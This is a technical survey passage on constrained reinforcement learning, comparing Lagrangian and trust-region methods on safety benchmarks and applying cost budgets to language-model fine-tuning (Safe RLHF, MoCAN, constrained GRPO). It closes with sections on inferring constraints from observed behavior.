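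The optimizer may also explain why Lagrangian methods have a reputation for erratic costs. In the same eight tasks, the standard deviation of the cost averaged 55 for PPO-Lagrangian, 16 for CPO and 14 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Without a budget, it was 95 for PPO and 22 for TRPO. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from PPO, unless OmniSafe calculated the standard deviation differently for the two groups. Ji and colleagues also report that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swings further above and below the budget than CPO's, and they attribute this to the difference between Lagrangian and projection methods. However, the two algorithms also use different optimizers, so this comparison can't separate the two factors.

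*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was designed to avoid this problem by running CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on TRPO with the same network size and training procedure. It has seven kinds of tasks and eight kinds of safety constraints, and its robots include drones and robot arms. It also includes a Lagrangian method called TRPO-FAC, which trains an extra network to output a separate cost weight for each state. TRPO-FAC could penalize speed more heavily in a crowded corridor than in an empty storeroom, which CPO and ordinary Lagrangian methods cannot do.

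### Violations during training

A policy that is within budget at the end of training may have caused a lot of harm earlier. Violations during training all matter if the robot learns in the real world, but they don't matter if training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy controls a real robot.

Milosevic and colleagues measured both in their tests of C-TRPO, the method that builds the budget into the trust region. They used nine comparison methods and eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps. For violations during training they used cost regret, which adds up the excess over all training iterations and counts iterations within budget as zero:

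$$\text{cost regret} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

Exceeding the budget by 5 in each of ten iterations gives a regret of 50, as does exceeding it by 50 in a single iteration. Iterations below the budget do not reduce the regret.

Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO's final policies met the budget and had competitive returns, while those of CPO and CUP exceeded the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies also met the budget, but its cost regret was notably higher than that of the other methods that met the budget. C-TRPO had similar regret to PCPO but earned more reward.

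C-TRPO differs from CPO in its trust region and in its recovery rule, which continues recovery until the cost is well below the budget. Milosevic's group tested both methods with and without this rule. The rule reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it still had less cost regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region must account for some of the improvement. In a separate test on the Ant task, adding noise to the cost estimates increased C-TRPO's regret, so the method still depends on accurate cost predictions.

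### CSPO and the speed of recovery

In the most recent of these tests, Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, the Lagrangian method with an immediate correction for violations, with 11 other methods in nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used OmniSafe, five seeds and a cost budget of 25. They report the interquartile mean over the last 100 of 500 training epochs, each 20,000 steps long. This measure averages the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of unusual runs. The table shows return, then cost, for seven of the tasks.

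| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
| Point Button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| Car Goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| Car Button | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
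| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |

CSPO met the budget in all nine tasks. In the navigation tasks, it had the highest return among the methods that met the budget, though in Car Goal this depends on excluding PPO-Lagrangian, which exceeded the budget by 7%. HalfCheetah was an exception among the running tasks, with a return of 2,008 for CSPO and 2,871 for FOCOPS, which also stayed within budget.

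The paper introduces three measures of what happens when a policy goes over budget:

- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within budget.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. If the return falls from 20 to 19, the value is 0.95.
- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs over budget, leaving out the first 30% of training.

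The next table gives the average time to safety, then the number of violations.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | PID Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1 / 66 | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 | 21.5 / 215 | 9.3 / 98 |
| Point Button | 3.7 / 104 | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 | 9.5 / 130 | 12.2 / 126 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 | 24.0 / 150 | 21.4 / 125 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 | 8.1 / 79 | 6.3 / 36 |

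(The number of violations must count epochs rather than separate violations, since 112 violations lasting 7 epochs each would not fit into 500 epochs.)

CSPO recovered faster than four of the other methods in every task, but APPO, which also adds a quadratic penalty, recovered faster than CSPO in three of the nine tasks. Faster recovery did not always mean less total time over budget. In Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each spent about 122 epochs in violation, spread over roughly 24 short violations for CSPO and about 9 long ones for PPO-Lagrangian.

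Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods, so it rarely distinguishes them. In Hopper, however, PPO-Lagrangian kept 82% of its return and CSPO kept all of it. None of the three measures captures the size of a violation. With a cost limit of 25, a cost of 26 for ten epochs scores worse than a cost of 100 for two, even though the second adds 15 times as much cost regret. The recovery results in Belouadah et al. also exclude CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, so they don't show whether boundary methods recover faster than Lagrangian ones.

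### Other reasons for caution

The methods did not all receive the same tuning. CSPO used one correction strength for navigation and another for the running tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian used the same starting weight and step size throughout. Belouadah and colleagues show that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to both settings, so better values might have narrowed the gap.

A budget of 25 requires a much larger cost reduction in some tasks than in others. In OmniSafe's tests, PPO without a budget had a cost of 958 in Ant, so meeting the limit required a 97% reduction. In Point Goal, a 55% reduction would have been enough, yet most methods exceeded the limit there and met it in Ant. Using a single budget also tests only one point on each task's trade-off between reward and cost, which is why Spoor and colleagues recommend several.

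Results for the same method can differ more between two papers than results for different methods differ within one paper. In Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 13.0 in OmniSafe's table and 21.8 in the CSPO paper, although both used the same library, budget and number of steps. This difference of 8.8 is larger than CSPO's lead over any of the three methods shown beside it in that task. The two sources averaged their results differently, which may explain part of the difference.

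Finally, most of these papers test a method that their authors invented. In the CSPO paper, C-TRPO exceeded the budget in three of the four navigation tasks and earned less than CPO in all four, whereas the C-TRPO paper had reported final policies within budget on average. PCPO's lead over CPO also disappeared in other researchers' tests. Favoritism could explain these differences, but so could inventors' better knowledge of how to set up their own method. The OmniSafe results are more reassuring because, although several of the library's developers had worked on CUP, it had the highest average navigation cost of the six budgeted methods in the table.

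### Equal scores, different behavior

Even a fair benchmark test would measure only how much reward and cost each policy accumulates. Two agents in Point Goal could have the same benchmark results, with a return of 23 and an average cost of 24, even if one cuts across the edges of hazards in every episode and the other usually avoids them but occasionally drives straight through.

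## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem when they try to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. The policy is the language model, and an episode is one complete response. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. No simulator measures whether a response is helpful or harmful, so developers train two more networks to predict people's judgments, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

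The standard method without a budget is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A trust region moves along with the policy, but the reference stays where it is, so the penalty affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. With a budget, the problem becomes

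$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the scores for response $y$ to prompt $x$. All the averages are over prompts as well as responses.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the Lagrangian method to RLHF. Its experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave both harmless and harmful responses.

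The annotators first labeled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

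The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well. Such a shift doesn't matter for a reward, but it would make a cost budget meaningless. The cost model therefore also learned from the safety labels, which pushed its scores above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

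Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they constrained the average cost instead, with a budget of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The policy update is essentially PPO-Lagrangian, but the weight changes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(J_C-d).$$

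This keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor but makes a small weight change very slowly. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an excess of 2, a weight of 1 rises by about 0.08 and a weight of 0.1 by only 0.0008.

The method also splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost before dividing the sum by $1+\lambda$. The penalty's strength relative to the reward is then $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, so increasing the cost weight $\lambda$ also keeps the model closer to the reference.

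After three rounds, crowdworkers flagged 2.45% of the model's responses to test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the Lagrangian update alone, because each round also used new annotations, and the second and third added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses from the latest model.

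A narrower test compared the automatic weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. In theory, a better fixed weight should exist, and a finer search might have found it.

### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

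For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward $R-\lambda C$. Define a policy that reweights the reference model's responses:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$R-\lambda C=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_\lambda.$$

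Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-\lambda C]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only if $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique optimum. The ideal policy in FOCOPS has the same form, with the current policy in place of the reference policy.

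As an example, take a single prompt about dangerous chemicals with three possible responses, $\beta=1$ and a budget of 0.1:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reference | Optimum, $\lambda=0$ | Optimum, $\lambda=2.55$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| Safety advice | 1 | 0 | 50% | 36% | 78% |
| Full recipe | 2 | 1 | 30% | 59% | 10% |

Training on reward alone nearly doubles the probability of the recipe. A penalty weight of $\lambda = 2.55$ lowers it to 10%, which is exactly the budget. The advice stays 6.8 times as likely as the refusal, because $\lambda$ doesn't change the relative probability of responses with equal costs.

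Ordinary RLHF on the single reward $R-2.55\,C$, with the weight fixed from the start, would have the same optimal policy. The KL penalty rules out ties, as an entropy bonus does, so only one policy is optimal at this weight. The result assumes that the network can represent this policy and that training reaches it.

The constrained optimum is also the projection of the reward-only optimum $\pi_0$ onto the set of policies within the budget. This follows from the identity above with $\lambda=0$, by which maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. PCPO's two steps, improving the reward and then projecting, would give the same policy here if each could be carried out in full.

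*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly interprets Lagrangian methods as a search for the closest safe distribution. It derives the Safety-GRPO algorithm, whose target is a projected policy. In practice, Safety-GRPO uses $-\lambda$ times the cost as its reward and adjusts $\lambda$ to enforce the budget.

### Finding the weight before training

Because the optimum has a known form, it is possible to calculate the right weight without training the language model at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this by minimizing the dual function, the highest value of the Lagrangian at each weight. For a single budget it is

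$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{R-\lambda C}{\beta}\right)\right]+\lambda d.$$

The inner average uses only responses from the reference model, so one batch of scored responses is enough to estimate $D$ at every weight. The slope of $D$ is $d$ minus the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$. In the chemicals example, the slope at $\lambda=0$ is $0.1-0.59=-0.49$, so $D$ falls as the weight rises from zero and reaches its minimum at $\lambda=2.55$.

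The main algorithm, MoCAN, scores 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and finds the weight by gradient descent. It then trains the language model once on artificial preference pairs based on the summed score, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not require reinforcement learning. A variant called PECAN needs no separate reward or cost model. It trains one language model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, then infers the scores from how their probabilities differ from the reference model's.

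Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN and PECAN on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They set eight safety targets for MoCAN, each a required improvement over the reference model. The trained models nearly met them, and the dual function predicted the improvements well. At any given level of helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo judged MoCAN safer than the other methods, including DPO and the first released Safe RLHF model. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. The comparison included only one Safe RLHF model, so it doesn't show what a Lagrangian method could achieve with other budgets.

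With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated weight was too high, especially for strict targets. This is probably because the optimum for a strict target depends on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

Other methods still adjust $\lambda$ but need less memory and computation than Safe RLHF. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines Lagrangian updates with DPO to reduce the demands of training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

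### Budgets in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that standardizing rewards can cancel the cost weight $\lambda$. On harmful prompts, the reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gives a total of $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Their totals are 0.8 and 0.4 at $\lambda=0$, and 0 and −2 at $\lambda=4$. After standardization, they are 1 and −1 in both cases.

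The cancellation is complete only because the reward and the penalty measure the same thing. If a prompt had separate scores for helpfulness and harm, $\lambda$ would still change their balance within the group.

One remedy is to leave advantages unscaled. Girgis and colleagues proposed another, Constrained GRPO, earlier in 2026. It standardizes reward and cost separately before applying the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots controlled by vision-language models.

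A second problem is bias in the scorer. If the scorer overstates a behavior's rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles at a positive value below its cap holds the true rate at $d-b$ instead of the budget $d$. Han set budgets of 10% for harmful help on harmful prompts and 10% for refusals on harmless ones. His scorer, a small open language model, overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. Meeting the refusal budget would have required a true rate of −6%, so the weight on refusals kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. This pressure against refusing also weakened enforcement of the harm budget.

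Han used about 200 labels per question to fit a curve that converts the scorer's raw scores into realistic rates. He used the corrected scores for the penalty and the multiplier, but kept the raw scores in the basic reward, where only the ranking of responses matters. The table shows averages over three runs of a model with 2 billion parameters, tested on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless ones.

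| Advantages | Budgets | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained GRPO | Raw scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained GRPO | Corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Unscaled | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Unscaled | Raw scorer | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Unscaled | Corrected scorer | 6.1% | 4.0% |

With standard GRPO's advantages, harm was 10.2% even with the corrected budgets, no better than with no budgets. All these budgeted methods use Lagrangian penalties rather than projection, so the improvement from 7.6% to 4.8% comes from a better cost signal. The same language model provided the labels for the correction and judged the results, which might have favored the corrected runs. With labels from another model, however, harm in the unscaled version was 6.6%, close to the original 6.1%.

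Han also tested whether a fixed weight could replace the budget, using another scorer called Jev. In the budgeted run, the weight $\lambda$ peaked at 2.0 and settled at about 1.4, and 7.6% of responses were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, almost the same as the 12.2% without a budget. The runs lasted only 80 steps, so the path of the weight probably mattered as well as its final value. If training had reached the ideal optimum, the settled weight should have reproduced the budgeted result. These are single runs, and the budgeted method's result varied between 5.1% and 9.8% across seeds.

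### Projecting the safety gradient

Safety training can make a language model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss with OGPSA, a gradient projection method designed to protect general ability rather than enforce a cost limit.

The method computes gradients on small sets of general data, such as questions that test truthfulness. As in textbook gradient projection, it then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along those directions, even when that part would have improved general ability. Sun and colleagues set no budget for harm and include no Lagrangian method among their baselines.

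OGPSA was applied to supervised training on example responses followed by DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain over the starting model rose from 19.7% with ordinary safety training to 33.0% with OGPSA. This figure averages relative changes across ten tests, so a small change on a test with a low starting score can have a large effect on it. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the starting model scored 1.90%, ordinary safety training 0.28% and OGPSA 3.28%. The difference of three percentage points between the two methods adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement of 13.2.

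Compared with ordinary safety training, the method raised the score for following instructions from 43 to 58 and the score for resisting stereotypes from 73 to 88, but it lowered the score on WildChat, another safety test, from 59 to 46. A method that protects general ability can reduce safety, and without a budget nothing limits the reduction.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) is closer to the boundary methods. It adapts CPO's trust-region update to agents built on language models, without projecting the policy or the gradient. The method minimizes the price of model calls while keeping the answers above a minimum level of reliability, so "cost" here is the objective rather than the constraint.

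### When the cost is learned

In Circle, the simulator can check directly whether the robot has left the strip, whereas the cost of a language model's response is only a cost model's prediction. Safe RLHF's cost models ranked pairs of test responses correctly about 75% of the time. They separated safe from unsafe responses with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

Training can amplify such errors. If the cost model underestimates a response's cost by 1, that response's odds under the optimal model are multiplied by an extra $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, or about 13 in the chemicals example. The predicted cost can therefore meet the budget while the true cost exceeds it. Huang and colleagues prove that the violation grows at most in proportion to the cost model's error. However, they measure this error on the reference model's responses, and training makes other responses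 more likely. Collecting new annotations after each round, as Dai and colleagues did, helps correct errors on the current model's responses.

If the constraint requires an improvement over the reference model, as in MoCAN, overstating every response's cost by the same amount makes no difference because the error cancels. Such a constraint wouldn't fully solve Han's problem, because his scorer's error on harmful responses changed as the policy learned.

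*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for Lagrangian methods that use human preferences directly instead of fitting reward models. Collecting these preferences may require people to judge responses from many trial policies. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used in training to meet the harm constraints, including slightly altered copies that serve only to collect feedback.

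### What an average over prompts can hide

Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, so very safe responses, which have negative costs, can offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 5, the average is −3, which meets the budget from the later rounds. In Circle, a safe step has a cost of 0 and can't offset an unsafe one. Han's budgets also avoid this problem because they limit the probability of harm, which is never negative.

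*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. But a constraint on average harm, even if it held with certainty, would still allow harm to be concentrated on certain prompts. For example, if the constraint allowed 1% of responses to be harmful and 0.5% of prompts asked for help with a weapon, a model could comply with all of those requests and still meet the constraint.

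The optimal policy need not spread harm evenly across prompts. All prompts share one $\lambda$, as all states do in CPO, so a harmful response can still become more likely on prompts where its reward is high enough.

Separate budgets for different kinds of prompts reduce this problem. Han's harm budget covers only harmful requests, so ordinary questions can't dilute the average, but harm rates still vary widely among those requests. His best method averaged 4.8% harmful responses overall and 10.1% on one benchmark's image-based attacks. On HADES, a set of image attacks not used in training, the rate was 12.8%.

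## What behavior reveals about the role of the cost

Suppose an auditor can watch a trained agent act but doesn't know how it was trained. The developers may have set a budget for the cost, or they may have subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same policy in the same environment, the recorded behavior has the same distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only that behavior can tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to a budget and a penalty, so the auditor can distinguish them only where they lead to different policies.

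PPO-Lagrangian counts as a budget method here when it adjusts its penalty weight automatically, because it keeps changing the weight until the agent meets the cost budget. The final policy can therefore show, at most, whether training fixed the budget or the penalty weight.

### A cost that sits at the budget

An agent's average cost isn't enough to tell whether it was trained with a budget or a fixed penalty weight. If the average is 24.8 and the auditor knows that the developers had a limit of 25 in mind, a budget is a natural explanation, because CPO, PCPO and the automatic Lagrangian rules all push the cost toward a limit that binds. But a fixed weight can also produce a cost of 24.8, by luck or because someone searched for a weight that gave that result. A cost far below 25 isn't evidence of a fixed penalty either, since the agent may have had a budget that didn't affect it.

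An auditor can learn more from several agents than from one. In five of the tasks that Spoor and colleagues ran with a budget of 25, average costs clustered much more tightly around 25 under the gradient rule than under fixed weights chosen separately for each task. A single weight used for all tasks would probably scatter the costs even more. A cluster of costs around one number is therefore fairly good evidence of a budget, unless the environment explains it. If every route to every goal crosses the same hazard at a cost of 25, the costs of agents trained with a moderate penalty will also cluster around 25.

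### Randomizing between safe and risky actions

An agent that takes a risky shortcut in a quarter of its episodes might also seem to have had a cost budget, because a budget sometimes requires randomness, which is never necessary with a penalty alone.

However, a budget requires very little randomness. With finitely many states and actions, finding the best visit frequencies for state-action pairs is a linear program with one equation per state plus the budget constraint. Some optimal solution has no more nonzero frequencies than constraints. Each visited state needs at least one nonzero frequency, which leaves at most one extra, so some optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

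An agent like that would be much better evidence of a budget than one that is slightly random everywhere, because entropy bonuses, unfinished training and the Gaussian distributions that robot policies usually output all produce randomness in every state. Policies trained with deep reinforcement learning are therefore rarely free enough of other randomness for this test. A deterministic policy doesn't rule out a budget, because an agent that can choose its speed may meet the budget exactly by driving at a steady pace.

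When the objective includes an entropy bonus, observing the optimal policy cannot reveal whether the cost was limited by a budget or by the matching penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions that satisfy Slater's condition. With a strictly convex regularizer, such as the usual entropy bonus, the constrained problem has the same unique optimal policy as an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, for some fixed $\lambda$.

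### Retraining under changed conditions

In the one-state problem with an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, an agent with a budget of 0.25 and an agent with a fixed weight of 1.11 both pick the risky action A 25% of the time. The next table shows how often each agent picks A after the task changes and the agent is retrained to the optimum.

| Change before retraining | Budget of 0.25 | Weight fixed at 1.11 |
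|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Reward multiplied by 10 | 25% | almost 100% |
| Reward halved | 25% | 0.2% |
| Unavoidable extra cost of 0.1 per episode | 15% | 25% |
| Cost of A doubled | 12.5% | almost 0% |

When the reward is ten times as large, the budgeted agent can still pick A only a quarter of the time, and the weight that enforces this limit rises to 10.11. The penalized agent, whose weight is fixed, now gains almost 9 whenever it picks A. The unavoidable cost uses up part of the budget, so the budgeted agent has to pick A less often. It lowers the weighted sum equally for both actions, so the penalized agent's choice does not change.

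The second test is useful because some implementations make the first unreliable. With the gradient rescaling that Spoor and colleagues used, for instance, multiplying the reward by 10 also multiplies the effective penalty, so an agent with a fixed penalty weight could appear to have a budget. Adding the extra cost would still distinguish the two.

All of this depends on retraining. The two original policies are identical and neither takes the reward as an input, so if the auditor changes the reward without retraining them, both still pick A 25% of the time.

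Showing the agent the reward doesn't necessarily reveal whether it was trained with a cost limit or a fixed penalty. Suppose the reward for A is 1 in half the episodes and 10 in the other half, the agent sees it before choosing, and training limits the average cost over all episodes to 0.25. The best policy then picks A half the time when the reward is 10 and almost never when it is 1. This policy is also optimal under a fixed penalty of 10. A single limit on average cost produces one penalty weight for all states, so a frozen policy trained with that limit reacts to visible changes like one trained with a fixed penalty. Keeping the rate of choosing A at 25% for both rewards would require a separate limit for each.

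### A frozen policy that reacts

Policies that take a record of past costs as an input are an exception, such as the policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which takes the multipliers as an input. In their larger test, an agent moves around a square containing four regions and has to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. They train the policy on sampled sets of multipliers to maximize the weighted sum for each set. For example, if the first region's multiplier is 5 and the rest are zero, the agent heads for that region.

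After training, a region's multiplier continues to rise while the agent is outside the region and fall while the agent is inside it. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps each met all four requirements.

An auditor could test such an agent by blocking one region for a while. The region's multiplier would rise, and once the region reopened, the agent should spend extra time there to make up the shortfall. A policy trained with a fixed weight on each step would not compensate this way, because time already lost doesn't change the value of the next step. But a penalty on the total shortfall could produce the same behavior if the agent can observe that total. An ordinary CPO policy has no input that tracks the shortfall, so an agent that fails to compensate may still have been trained under a budget.

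### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Researchers have studied a problem similar to the auditor's. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or another agent. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually assumes the reward is known and infers a constraint instead.

Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), assume that the expert prefers high-reward routes, with some randomness, and never takes forbidden ones. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, where each constraint forbids one action in one state. For example, if two routes have equal rewards and the expert takes the left one all ten times, the unconstrained model gives those ten choices a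 probability of about one in a thousand. Forbidding the right-hand route raises the probability to 1.

This method looks for hard constraints, so it can't find a budget that allows some risk. In the one-state problem, the reward alone would make the agent pick A more than 99.99% of the time, so a rate of 25% is very surprising. A ban on A can't explain that rate, because the agent sometimes picks A in the recorded behavior.

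In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Malik, Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems by training a neural network to represent the constraint. They also transferred learned constraints to agents with different bodies or rewards.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe the search for a cost function as a game. One side trains the best policy whose cost, under the current guess at the function, is no higher than the expert's. The other side changes the guess to assign more cost to whatever the new policy does and the expert doesn't. They tested this on a simulated ant with either a speed limit or a boundary it should not cross. The search considered only linear constraints on speed or position, and it recovered the true limit in both cases, with three runs each.

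The experts in these tests came from a PID Lagrangian method, so every policy update they received used a weighted sum. The search still recovered the limits, because the weight had been adjusted to enforce a limit and because the search assumes from the start that a constraint exists. Finding a constraint therefore doesn't prove that training used a boundary method like CPO.

### The same data as a penalty

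*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that constraint inference can often be reduced to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) searches for a cost function $c$ and a weight $\lambda$, but behavior depends only on their product, so a cost of 2 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with a weight of 2. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each member, the weight can be fixed at 1 without loss of generality, which leaves an IRL problem with $r-c$ as the reward to infer. In continuous-control benchmarks, this simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones.

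However, a penalty that reproduces the expert's behavior in one task may fail in the next. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an inferred cost function with an inferred correction to the reward. In the one-state problem, the correction would be −1.11 for picking A. If the reward for A then rises from 1 to 10, the corrected reward is 8.89, so a new agent almost always picks A. A new agent trained with the inferred cost and the budget picks A 25% of the time.

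Yue and colleagues prove the general point for finite problems. A transferred cost function keeps the new policy safe where the critical regions of the two environments overlap, whereas changes in reward or transitions can cancel a transferred correction. However, the correction needs fewer samples. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the cost function by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. The real difference may be smaller, since both numbers are upper bounds.

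### What one environment can identify

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the costs and budgets but not the reward. One of their examples has a single state, two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and an entropy bonus of strength 1. The agent would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%.

An observer who ignores the rule and infers the difference in reward from the 75% rate gets $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, instead of 2. The missing 0.90 is the cost weight. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference would produce the same rate when the budget binds, however strongly the agent would otherwise prefer the risky action.

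Their general theorem describes every reward function that fits an optimal policy when Slater's condition holds. Starting from one reward that fits, an observer can add any positive multiple of a cost whose budget the policy uses in full, and can lower the reward of actions the policy never takes. The observer can also apply potential shaping, which adds $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]$ to the reward in each state $s$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ can be any function. Shaping never changes which policy is best, because over a whole episode these terms cancel except for the value at the starting state, which is the same for all policies.

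Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested what this means for transfer on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas. They used each method to infer a reward from the expert's exact visit frequencies, then measured how much worse the resulting policy was than the best one, first with the restrictions and then without them. The score combines the average reward per step, which is at most 0.5, with an entropy bonus.

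| Treatment of the restrictions | Cells that may carry reward | Loss with restrictions | Loss without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20 on the edge | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Included | All 36 | practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | All 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The method in the last row modeled the expert's caution as a dislike of the restricted cells. This worked almost perfectly while the restrictions applied but failed badly once they were lifted. The failure appeared only after the researchers computed a new policy for the new conditions, as in the retraining tests above.

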